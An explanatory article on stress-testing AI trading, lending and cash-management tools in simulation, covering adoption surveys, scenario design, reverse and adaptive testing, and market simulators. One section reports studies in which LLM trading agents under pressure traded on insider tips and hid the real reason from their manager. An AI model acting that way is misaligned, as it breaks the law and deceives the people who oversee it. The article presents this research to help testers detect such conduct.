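# Stress-testing AI economic decision tools in simulation before deployment

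## What are AI economic decision tools, and what is a simulation-based stress test of one?

An AI economic decision tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to make or recommend decisions about money, such as which shares to buy, whom to lend to, what price to charge, or when to pay a supplier. Many recent tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and produces decisions by generating text. A simulation-based stress test runs such a tool under severe but plausible conditions in a simulated setting, where no real money moves, and records what the tool does and what its actions cause.

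Banks and their supervisors already use stress tests to estimate whether a bank's capital would survive a deep recession. A simulation-based stress test of an AI economic decision tool examines the tool's decisions instead. Crises are rare, so a tool may run for years before one occurs, and its owner would rather see how it behaves in a simulated crisis first. The test's predictive validity is the degree to which its results match what the same tool later does in use.

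### What the tools decide, and with what authority

Trading tools choose what to buy and sell, in what quantity and how fast. Pricing tools set what a shop, a landlord or an airline charges. Lending tools score applicants, set terms, or approve and refuse loans, and vendors sell them largely on speed. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells AI systems to financial firms, said a small business could get its answer within five minutes instead of 14 days, in an interview in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

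Cash and payment tools decide where a firm keeps its money and when it pays. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that applications to the testing schemes of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, include several pilots of payments by AI. Policy tools help a public body choose a setting such as a tax rate or an interest rate. The British systems described in National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) look for suspicious patterns rather than set policy. The FCA is preparing one to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale-market transactions, and the competition authority uses another to scan public tender data for signs of bid-rigging.

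These differences affect how long a test has to run. A bad trade shows up in the account within seconds, while a bad loan may take two years to default, so testers of a lending tool have to simulate a much longer period to see how its loans turn out.

A tool's authority matters as much as its subject. It may advise a person who then decides and acts, prepare an order or payment for a person to approve, or act by itself, with people seeing the result afterwards. Strictly, an AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Firms use the word more loosely, and the surveys count many systems that only advise as agents. According to PYMNTS, the FCA's Mills Review of July 2026 forecast that AI in consumer finance would move in time from making recommendations to acting for customers within agreed limits.

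### How widely financial firms use them

The most detailed recent count comes from the United Kingdom. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the subject, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which held the detailed questions on agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to do so within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown by authority:

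| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy: a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares overlap because one firm can run several agents. The 2% is two of the 105 firms. Nearly half of the firms had systems that carry out actions within rules fixed beforehand, as the second row of the table shows. Most newspaper accounts put the 80% beside the 2%, which could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that almost no agent in British finance does anything without a person. Most of these actions are not economic decisions, though. Office productivity and coding agents were the most common types, and no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive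 activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, even including plans for the coming year.

The share of firms using AI was 58% in 2022 and 75% in 2024, but comparisons between surveys need care because the regulators changed both the range of firms they asked and the scope of the questions. Legal 500 notes that the results describe the participating firms, not the sector. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) drew on 118 firms. Participation in the latest round was voluntary (Whittaker, 2026), and firms with something to report may be more willing to respond. Large firms also dominate the totals, with ten respondents accounting for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). (The same article applies the 80%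 to respondents in general, without giving the base of 105.) A government survey of early 2025, cited in the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, put adoption in finance and real estate at 21%, which shows how much the choice of firms matters. The rise from 75% to 86% is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is spreading, and the breakdown by authority is the more useful part of the survey.

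Reports from trading firms are consistent with this. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026. A week later, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, it found that 30% were using AI agents and another 25% were running pilots, some of them in trading-related work.

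The figures are higher outside finance. The consultancy EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government for *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). It found that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. The gap between this 21% and the British 9% is hard to interpret because the sectors differ, the respondents assessed themselves, and "initiating a transaction" could cover anything from a bond trade to an order for office paper.

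Many firms have a limited understanding of how their AI tools work. In the British survey, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for systems from outside suppliers, Lewis Silkin reports. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants argued that the traditional approach of tracing how inputs map to outputs no longer works for complex models. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around outcomes. A stress test meets that need because testers can observe the tool's behaviour without access to its internals. In October 2026 the FCA said it expects firms to stress-test AI systems and have fallback options, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

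### The five parts of a test

A test consists of the tool being tested, an environment, a scenario, a set of measures and a pass criterion. In an imaginary example, a manufacturer holds £40 million in cash: £16 million at Bank A, £12 million at Bank B, and £12 million in a money-market fund, which invests in short-term debt and normally lets investors withdraw the same day. An LLM-based assistant is allowed to move money among the three without approval. The firm's only rule is that no bank may hold more than £18 million of its cash. On Friday it must pay £19 million in wages and suppliers' bills, and it expects £8 million from customers before then.

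The tool under test is the assistant as the firm would run it, with its model, prompts, data feeds and built-in limits. Changing the prompts or the model version makes it a different tool, which the old result doesn't cover. If a treasurer approves large transfers, the testers also have to decide who plays the treasurer. If the stand-in approves everything, they are testing the assistant without its main safeguard.

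The testers build an environment of everything the assistant receives and acts on: a clock, interest rates, news, messages from the banks, and simulated accounts whose balances change when the assistant sends an instruction. A few fixed rules may be enough to run this environment for the firm, but a trading tool may need an artificial market with other traders in it.

The scenario is the course of events that the test imposes. On Monday the simulated news carries a report of heavy losses at Bank A. On Tuesday the fund suspends withdrawals for a week. The customers who owe £8 million pay ten days late. (Testers can also work in the other direction. In a reverse stress test they start from a failure, such as unpaid wages, and search for the conditions that would produce it.)

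Suppose the assistant responds to Monday's news by moving all £16 million out of Bank A and into the fund. The move looks prudent and breaks no rule. By Tuesday the firm cannot access £28 million, and on Friday it has £12 million at Bank B to meet payments of £19 million, leaving it £7 million short. If customers had paid on time, it would have had £20 million, and nobody would have noticed a problem. A more cautious assistant moves £6 million from Bank A to Bank B, which brings Bank B to its limit. The firm can then draw on £28 million at the two banks on Friday, as long as Bank A stays open.

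The measures are the quantities that testers record during a run, which here are the lowest level of available cash, missed payments, time spent over a limit, and fees. For a trading tool, they would add the drawdown, the fall in portfolio value from a peak to the lowest point after it. The pass criterion defines which results are acceptable. Testers should write it down before the first run, because it is easy to find a reason to dismiss the £7 million afterwards. For the assistant, the criterion might be that every Friday payment goes out on time and no limit is exceeded in 200 runs. Repeated runs are necessary because an LLM can make different decisions from identical inputs. Even if all 200 runs pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound applies only to this scenario.

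### Benchmarks, backtests and live trials

Firms can check a tool in other ways, such as a question-and-answer benchmark that asks the assistant what a treasurer should do when a fund suspends withdrawals and marks the answer. An assistant could get full marks and still make Monday's mistake. Its answer to one benchmark question doesn't affect the next, whereas in the stress test its decision on Monday leads to the damage on Friday.

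A backtest runs a strategy on recorded past data. The manufacturer could replay its bank balances and market rates from the spring of 2020 and let the assistant make the transfers. The events are real, which is a great advantage over invented scenarios, but the record contains only the crises that happened. Recorded prices also do not react to the strategy's trades, so a backtest leaves out price impact, the change in price that a participant causes by buying or selling. This omission hardly matters for £40 million in bank deposits, but it can determine the result for a fund that has to sell a tenth of a stock's daily trading volume.

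In a limited live trial, the tool works in the real world with small sums or few customers, so banks, customers and markets react as they really would. The FCA has a scheme for this called AI Live Testing. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables thought that this scheme and the FCA's "supercharged" sandbox were together sufficient for testing. However, testers cannot make a bank get into trouble during the trial, and a trial small enough to be safe is usually too small to move a market. It makes sense to run the live trial last, because it is the only one of these checks that can lose real money.

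### Losing money, breaking rules, harming others

A stress test can check whether the tool loses money, breaks rules, or harms others. Each question needs its own measures and sometimes its own environment, and a tool that passes on one may still fail on another.

The manufacturer's £7 million shortfall belongs under the first heading. The second would apply if the assistant moved all £16 million from Bank A to Bank B. The firm could pay everyone on Friday, so the run would pass a test that measured only cash, but Bank B would then hold £28 million against a limit of £18 million. Testers have to record breaches separately because a tool may do well financially by ignoring a constraint. That constraint may be a firm's own limit, as here, or a law against manipulating prices or discriminating among borrowers.

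Harm to others is harder to test. If a hundred firms of the same size use the same assistant, read the same report about Bank A on Monday and each withdraw £16 million, the bank loses £1.6 billion of deposits in a day. It may then fail, even if it could have survived the report alone. Economists call it herding when many participants take the same action at about the same time. In the test with one manufacturer, the script determined what happened to Bank A regardless of what the assistant did, so the assistant could pass that test for every one of the hundred firms.

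### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Something of this kind happened on the US stock market, with much simpler software. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within little more than half an hour. Staff of two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's page *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*. According to the official executive summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Many of the nearly 8,000 individual shares and exchange-traded funds traded that day fell and recovered in the same way.

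The investigators traced the fall to one large sale in a nervous market. At 2:32 p.m. an investor, identified by Mother Jones (2010) as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* reported that the contracts were worth about $4.1 billion and that the investor was selling them to hedge shares it owned. The program's only rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

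A rule tied to volume is reasonable if high volume means that many buyers are present, but that afternoon it didn't. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another, and each resale counted as volume. For example, if 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000, although no lasting buyer has appeared. Faster selling pushes the price down, and other participants sell or withdraw in response.

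CME, which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, disputed the emphasis on this one order. The 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling, and market sentiment had turned well before. If CME is right, some of the blame shifts from the order to other traders' reactions. That makes the case more relevant to testing, because a test of the order alone leaves those reactions out.

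The selling program would have passed a backtest on the recorded data of 5 May, the day before the crash, because the backtest would have let it sell its 75,000 contracts at the recorded prices without affecting the recorded volume. A backtest on the data of 6 May would include the crash, but the crash would occur in the replay even if the program sold nothing. A simulation in which the selling can cause the crash needs other participants who respond to the program and to one another. Agent-based models simulate many such participants separately, and market outcomes arise from their interactions.

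## Where do the crisis scenarios come from?

Even in a simulated market where traders react to one another, testers still need a crisis scenario. They can replay a past crisis, ask experts to write one, have a model generate one, or use a program to search for events that make the tool fail. Combining these sources makes sense because each misses crises that another can produce.

### Replaying past crises

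A replay feeds the tool the prices, news and payment delays of a real crisis in their original order. Like a backtest, it is limited to crises that have happened, but the record contains awkward details that an expert might not think of. Replaying a famous crisis may also be a poor test of an LLM, which could identify the crisis and its outcome from its training data.

A replay also leaves out anything the simulator can't represent. On 12 March 2020, known as Black Thursday, the price of Ethereum fell by more than 40% within hours. MakerDAO, a lending system that issues a stablecoin (a token designed to hold a fixed price, usually one dollar), had to auction its borrowers' collateral. The network was so congested that the usual bidding programs failed to submit competitive bids, and a few bidders took about $8 million of collateral for almost nothing. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust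 Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, 2026) uses a "replica" of that day to test a program that manages a stablecoin's reserves. The replica combines a 15% price fall, a collapse in sentiment and a withdrawal of liquidity. Its price fall is much smaller than Ethereum's, and it omits the congestion, which caused much of the damage.

### Scenarios written by experts

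Supervisors who test banks usually start from a written story, such as a global recession with rising interest rates, and attach figures to it. Experts can write scenarios that have never happened, for example by combining a bank failure with a cloud outage or adding a false news headline. Demand for such combinations is growing. At a conference in October 2026, speakers urged banks' chief risk officers to run "creative" stress tests for interconnected risks (Lai, 2026, *CROs urged to use ‘creative’ stress tests for interconnected risks*).

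Writing scenarios takes a lot of expert time, and experts tend to write about dangers they already worry about. An AI tool may fail on something no risk officer would put in a scenario, such as a customer's email that the tool mistakes for an instruction. The figures in scenarios are also often too coarse. A trading tool can't do much with quarterly economic growth, so testers have to turn it into headlines, messages and minute-by-minute prices. These additions may affect the tool's decisions more than the original scenario does.

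### Scenarios generated by models

A statistical generator learns from past data how prices, interest rates and other risk factors move together, then produces new combinations. Past data contains few extreme days, so the generator has to extrapolate. The method in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) makes observed samples more extreme while preserving the combinations of factors that cause large losses. It reproduced the pattern of stressed losses in two model financial networks. A real market could still behave differently outside the recorded range, for example if a lender that had always lent stopped.

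LLMs can write a crisis scenario's narrative as well as its figures. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) asked LLMs for severe but plausible downturns in the G7 countries. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the revised version uses model runs from August 2026. Each run produces 840 scenarios by combining the seven countries with 30 prompt templates and four context settings (with or without data on similar countries, and with or without news headlines). For each scenario, the LLM returns economic growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate for the end of 2027, with a written rationale. An automatic filter rejects absurd or contradictory figures, and fixed formulas convert the rest into losses on a portfolio of 60% US shares, 30% US government bonds and 10% gold.

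Soleimani compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard prompts gave a range for how far growth should fall short of the International Monetary Fund's forecast. GPT's average shortfalls were within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of each range, despite an instruction not to default to the middle. As controls, Soleimani repeated the GPT run with identical settings and then without the ranges. Removing the ranges reduced the average shortfall from 3.85 to 2.20 percentage points, but GPT still labelled 95% of these milder downturns "severe". The person who writes the prompt therefore largely decides how bad the crisis is. The ten worst scenarios for the portfolio all came from one template, about contagion from emerging markets.

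A reviewer who reads only the stories could easily miss this. Soleimani used a text classifier to score how bad each rationale sounded. In the two more severe categories, which held nearly three-quarters of GPT's scenarios, the score had almost no relation to the fall in growth. Nobody has checked the classifier against expert judgement, so the true link may be stronger. The automatic filter was little help either, as it rejected only 0.2% of GPT's output. Llama's scenarios were more varied, but in about 90% of them the stated change didn't match the scenario's figures.

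The portfolio losses need even more caution. In the average scenario, the loss that the portfolio would exceed in one quarter out of 20 was 3.9 times the same measure calculated from past returns, and 2.4 times the measure from another standard risk model. Both multiples depend on the assumption that share prices fall by 3.5% for each percentage point of lost growth. Soleimani tried to estimate the size of this fall from 43 quarters of US data but got no usable result.

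In the repeat run, only 54% of the individual growth figures matched the first run, while the average losses hardly changed. A firm that wants to retest an updated tool on the same crisis should therefore save the scenario, because asking the LLM again may produce a different one. The firm should also set the severity itself and leave the LLM to write the details, which is close to the role Soleimani recommends.

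A crisis can also develop from the actions of simulated participants. In a study by You and colleagues, an artificial stablecoin market has 12 participants: five traders, three liquidity providers (who supply the funds that others trade against), two arbitrageurs and two attackers who try to push the coin off its target price. Each run lasts 100 steps, with a shock at step 30. Over 1,200 runs of the Black Thursday replica, the coin's largest deviation from its target averaged 3.2% under the new reserve program, compared with 7.4% under an existing design whose risk estimates omitted 2020. The researchers had tuned some of the new program's settings under Black Thursday conditions, which may explain part of its advantage.

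You et al. also argue that LLM agents are better stress testers than random shocks because they respond to the meaning of news, invent new attacks and leave written reasons for their actions. They did not measure any of these advantages. All 1,200 runs used mock agents, simpler programs that imitate crisis behaviour at about a thousandth of the cost. LLM agents appeared only in a small trial with DeepSeek V3, which generated three crisis scenarios. All three headlines had the same sentiment score, so the trial provides little evidence that LLM agents produce varied scenarios.

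### What "severe but plausible" means in numbers

Any of these sources can produce a crisis too mild to be useful or too extreme to be worth preparing for. For a portfolio with fixed holdings, a standard method finds the worst loss among scenarios within a chosen distance of normal conditions. Let w be the list of portfolio weights and x a list of returns, one for each asset. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each return normally varies and how the returns move together. If we set the average returns to zero, the scenario's distance from normal conditions, called the Mahalanobis distance, is √(x′Σ⁻¹x). It counts standard deviations but allows for correlation, so the distance is larger when two assets that usually move together move apart.

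Suppose we accept every scenario with a distance of at most k. The loss is −w′x, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't exceed √(w′Σw) × √(x′Σ⁻¹x). The worst loss is therefore

**k × √(w′Σw)**

which is k times the portfolio's own standard deviation. The scenario that causes it is x = −kΣw / √(w′Σw).

Take a portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, with annual volatilities (standard deviations of the yearly return) of 20% and 10%. Its variance is 0.12² + 0.04² + 2 × ρ × 0.12 × 0.04, where ρ is the correlation between shares and bonds. With k = 3, the results are:

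| Correlation | Portfolio's standard deviation | Worst loss | Fall in shares | Fall in bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.7% | 41% | 58% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 15.7% | 47% | 60% | 28% |

The second row matters because assets that normally offset one another often fall together in a crisis. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) treats the parameters behind the correlations as uncertain and searches for their worst combination within a similar distance limit, so testers don't have to guess the higher correlation.

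The probability of a scenario lying beyond a given k depends on the number of risk factors. If returns follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each risk factor, and *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) uses this to convert a distance into a probability. With two factors, only about 1% of scenarios lie beyond k = 3. With ten, about 53% do, so "three standard deviations" would describe an ordinary year. Testers should therefore choose the probability first and calculate k from it.

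The formula also depends heavily on the data used to estimate Σ. When You and colleagues added 2020 to their stablecoin price data, the total variance rose to about seven times its previous level, so volatility, the square root of variance, rose to about 2.7 times. A move of three standard deviations in the calm data without 2020 would be little more than one standard deviation in the longer record.

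### Working backwards from a failure

Reverse stress testing uses the same measure of distance but starts from the damage. For the 60/40 portfolio, it has four steps:

1. Define the failure, for example a loss of 30% in a year.
2. Find the scenarios that cause it. Here they are all the combinations of returns for which the portfolio loses 30% or more.
3. Choose the one closest to normal conditions. At a correlation of 0.3, shares fall by 42% and bonds by 12%, at a distance of 30 / 13.7, or about 2.2 standard deviations.
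4. Look for other failures that are almost as plausible.

A firm that stops at the third step and prepares only for the likeliest failure may overlook another that is nearly as likely. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) adds two sets of scenarios to the most plausible one that breaches a bank's capital requirement. One set contains small variations on that scenario. The other contains every breach that is nearly as plausible, and these can look quite different.

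### Why the formula fails for a tool that trades

So far the weights w have stayed the same throughout the crisis, but an AI tool may change them after every price move or headline. Suppose three £100 portfolios each start with £60 in shares and £40 in bonds, and bond prices stay flat. The first portfolio never trades. After the first price move, the tool running the second sells all its shares, while the tool running the third puts everything into shares.

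| Path of share prices | No trading | Tool sells all shares | Tool buys only shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down 20%, then up 25% | No change | 12% loss | 10% gain |
| Down 20%, then down 20% | 21.6% loss | 12% loss | 29.6% loss |

On the first path, share prices end where they began, so a formula based only on the overall change shows no stress. The selling tool still loses 12%. The buying tool gains on that path and does worst on the second. Testers therefore can't work out the worst scenario from market data alone. They have to run the tool, see what it does and choose the next event accordingly. With an LLM, even the wording of a headline may change the trade. Ten possible events on each of five days make 100,000 paths, so testers need a program to search them.

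### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers had a similar problem with aircraft. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, looked for the likeliest sequences of events in which a system that warns pilots about other aircraft fails to prevent a near-collision. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours actions that scored well. Applied to the manufacturer's cash assistant, it would work like this:

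1. The testers list the events that can happen on each simulated day, such as a rumour about a bank or a late customer payment, and give each a probability. They define failure as an unpaid bill.
2. A search program chooses Monday's events in place of a random-number generator. The assistant reacts, the balances change, and the search program chooses Tuesday's events.
3. Each event costs points according to the logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely event costs more. A failure earns a large bonus. A run without a failure loses points according to how much cash was left over, which tells the search program whether it came close.
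4. The search program repeats this over many runs and reports the failure with the best score.

The score uses logarithms because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its events, and adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying them. Among paths that lead to failure, the one with the highest score is therefore the most likely.

The scripted crisis consisted of the report about Bank A, the fund's suspension and the late customer payments. If these events are independent and have probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the path has a probability of one in a million. The search might show that a rumour about Bank A, with a probability of 1 in 20, is enough to trigger the same transfer into the fund, which would make the failure five times as likely as the testers thought. They could not have learned this from market data, because it depends on how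 the assistant behaves.

The search program returns the most likely failure it found, which may not be the most likely one that exists. The result also depends on probabilities that the testers often have to guess. Some failures may come from a flaw in the simulator, such as a rounding error that makes a bank account lose money, so someone has to read the failures before anyone changes the tool. Testers should also rerun a failing path many times to see whether the failure was a fluke.

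### How many runs are enough?

A search can find failures, but to estimate how often they occur, testers draw scenarios at random and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence when no run fails. The 200 clean runs in the manufacturer's pass criterion gave a limit of 1.5%, and a limit of 0.1% would take 3,000.

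Scenarios built from the same template may not be independent. The 840 scenarios in one of Soleimani's runs come from 30 templates, and the template determined most of the variation in losses under GPT. If the template also determines whether a tool fails, then a tool that survives all 840 scenarios has given the testers only 30 independent results. The rule then gives a limit of about 10%, compared with about 0.4% if all 840 were independent.

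The bound also applies only to the mix of scenarios that the testers sampled. If customers pay on time in every run, 3,000 runs without a failure don't show what happens when they pay late. Testers can't apply the 3/n rule to an adaptive search that finds no failure, because each run in the search depends on the results of earlier ones. They need random runs to estimate a failure rate and a search to look for rare failures, since 3,000 random runs would probably miss a path with a probability of one in 200,000, like the one that starts with a rumour.

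### Tempting a tool to break the rules

In the scenarios so far, the tool fails because it makes a poor decision. Testers can also build a situation in which breaking a rule is profitable. The best-known example is *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023). The researchers made GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the trading agent of an imaginary firm. The firm was doing badly, its manager wanted better results, and the agent's search for safe trades had failed. A colleague then passed on a tip about a merger that the public didn't know about. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It often bought the shares anyway, and it consistently hid the real reason when it reported to its manager.

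The researchers had not told the model to cheat or lie. They also varied the setting, such as by reducing the pressure or changing the perceived risk of getting caught, to see which features affected its behaviour. This variation is worth copying in a test of the cash assistant. Bank B might offer extra interest on any deposit above the firm's limit of £18 million, just after the treasurer has complained about poor returns. The testers would run the same week without the complaint, and again without the offer. They would record any breach separately from the assistant's explanation of it, because an honest report gives the treasurer a chance to reverse the transfer.

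GPT-4 is several generations old, and its behaviour in 2023 is poor evidence about a tool that a firm would buy now. But a later model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also concealed insider trading when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) put it in the same situation in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They did this to collect examples of deception that they could try to detect from the model's internal activity. We can't tell from this result whether such behaviour has become more or less common.

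## How does a simulated market work, and how is a tool connected to it?

Testing a trading tool requires a scenario and a market where prices move and the tool can trade with other participants. The more detailed simulators copy how a stock exchange works, so the tool can send the same orders it would send to a real one.

### The order book

An exchange keeps a limit order book for each share, which is a queue of offers that nobody has accepted yet. A bid is an offer to buy, and an ask is an offer to sell. The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask. *Scalable Agent-Based Modeling for Complex Financial Market Simulations* (Wheeler and Varner, 2023) uses "liquidity" to mean how easy it is to trade at a stable price. An illiquid share has few orders in its book and a wide spread. Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, which are firms that keep both bids and asks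 in the book.

Suppose the book for a share looks like this:

| Bids | Asks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 shares at £9.99 | 1,500 shares at £10.01 |
| 2,000 shares at £9.98 | 2,000 shares at £10.02 |
| 3,000 shares at £9.96 | 2,500 shares at £10.04 |
| 4,000 shares at £9.93 | 4,000 shares at £10.07 |

A tool can send a limit order, which sets the worst price it will accept and waits in the order book if nobody takes it. It can also send a market order, which trades at once at the best prices available. If it sends a market order to sell 5,000 shares, the exchange matches the order with the highest bids, taking the oldest first when prices are equal. The tool sells 1,000 shares at £9.99, 2,000 at £9.98 and 2,000 at £9.96, an average of £9.974. The best bid is now £9.96, so the sale has lowered the midpoint between bid and ask by 0.15%, from £10.00 to £9.985, before anyone else has reacted.

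### One step, from data to reaction

In simple simulations, participants take turns. Real exchanges have no turns, so detailed simulators use a queue of messages, each stamped with its arrival time. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019), one of the best-known simulators of this kind, can run tens of thousands of trading agents against a simulated exchange, with messages modelled on those of the NASDAQ stock exchange. A central program called the kernel tracks the simulated time. According to *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it accounts for computing time and network delays and prevents agents from acting on information from the future.

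In such a simulator, one step for an LLM-based trading tool could go like this:

1. At 10:00:00 the exchange publishes the book above, and the news feed carries a profit warning. Both reach the tool 20 milliseconds later.
2. The tool takes three seconds to decide to sell 5,000 shares. Meanwhile a market maker cancels the bid at £9.99 and a faster trader sells to the bidders at £9.98.
3. The order takes another 20 milliseconds to reach the exchange, which matches it with the bids that are left. The tool sells 3,000 shares at £9.96 and 2,000 at £9.93, an average of £9.948.
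4. The exchange reports the trade to the tool and publishes the new prices. Some traders sell because the price is falling, others buy because the share looks cheap, and market makers widen their spreads. The tool makes its next decision from the book that they leave behind.

The delay cost the tool 2.6 pence a share. Latency, the delay between an event and the arrival of the tool's response, is easy to leave out of a simulator. *A Cloud-Native Globally Distributed Financial Exchange Simulator for Studying Real-World Trading-Latency Issues* (2019) noted that most market simulations did not model it, so they could not test strategies that profit from small differences in timing. Byrd and colleagues' simulator lets the user set a separate delay for each pair of participants. *StockSim* (Papadakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) is a test platform for LLM traders that includes latency and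 slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price it gets.

With an LLM, most of the delay usually comes from the model writing its answer. If the simulator had stopped the clock while the model wrote, the shares would have sold at £9.974. Testers should measure the delay on the service the firm will use, preferably at a busy time, since many customers may query the same model when bad news arrives.

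### What a replay of recorded prices leaves out

Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, used one simulator both to replay recorded markets and to run artificial ones. They see the missing price impact as a key weakness of replays, and a standard rule gives an idea of how much it matters. In the form that Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MarS*, quote, the price impact of an order is proportional to the share's volatility σ times the square root of Q/V, where Q is the size of the order and V is the total volume traded in the market. If both σ and V are daily figures and the constant is about one, then

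**price impact ≈ σ × √(Q/V)**

Selling a tenth of a day's volume in a share with a daily volatility of 2% therefore moves the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6%. In a replay, the sale has no effect on the price. The average cost is lower than the final impact because the tool sells its first shares before the price has moved much. If the price follows the same square-root curve during the sale, the average cost is two-thirds of the final impact.

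| Order as a share of the day's volume | Final price impact | Average cost | Cost on a £10 million sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.04% | £4,000 |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.13% | £13,000 |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.42% | £42,000 |
| 25% | 1.00% | 0.67% | £67,000 |

A strategy might buy a tenth of a day's volume, sell it some days later and earn 0.5% each time in a backtest. If the purchase's effect on the price has faded before the sale begins, the two trades cost 0.84%, and the strategy loses money.

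Testers should always deduct this cost from a backtest, since doing so takes little effort. But the rule describes average impact in ordinary markets. The large sell order in the Flash Crash was 1.3% of the day's volume. Even with a daily volatility of 3%, the rule gives an impact of only about 0.3%, far less than prices actually fell. Deducting the cost can't show whether other traders' reactions caused the rest of the fall, because a backtest contains no other traders.

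Replays are still common. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tests a trading algorithm on recorded orders for the same type of futures contract in 2025. The algorithm has to buy 100 contracts and sell 100 every ten minutes. The paper states that its simulator does not model market impact, so the measured cost has no component that grows with order size. That may be acceptable for 100 contracts, but not for an order as large as the one in the Flash Crash.

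### Four kinds of market

The environments differ mainly in what reacts to the tool:

| Environment | What reacts to the tool's orders | Source of the other traders' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Nothing | The record itself |
| Rule-based agent-based model | Programmed traders | Rules written by the designer |
| Simulator learned from market data | A statistical model of orders or prices | Patterns in past trading |
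| Market of LLM agents | LLMs playing investors | Prompts, and whatever the LLM learned in training |

Some simulators use both recorded data and artificial traders. ABIDES can both replay a historical order book and run artificial traders, and *SIMP* combines recorded order-book data with synthetic agents that drive the price.

### Traders that follow rules

The simplest background traders have no strategy. In one example, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) runs 100 of these "zero-intelligence" agents in ABIDES. Wheeler and Varner use a slightly more varied mix. Some agents send only market orders, which remove offers from the book, others send only limit orders, which add them, and market makers do both. A fourth group behaves more strategically, because earlier work suggested that markets without such traders are too volatile.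 Their model reproduced several but not all of the usual statistical properties of real markets, and they hadn't fitted it to historical data.

*ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) gave ABIDES the standard interface for reinforcement learning, so a learning tool can trade in the simulated market without a custom connection.

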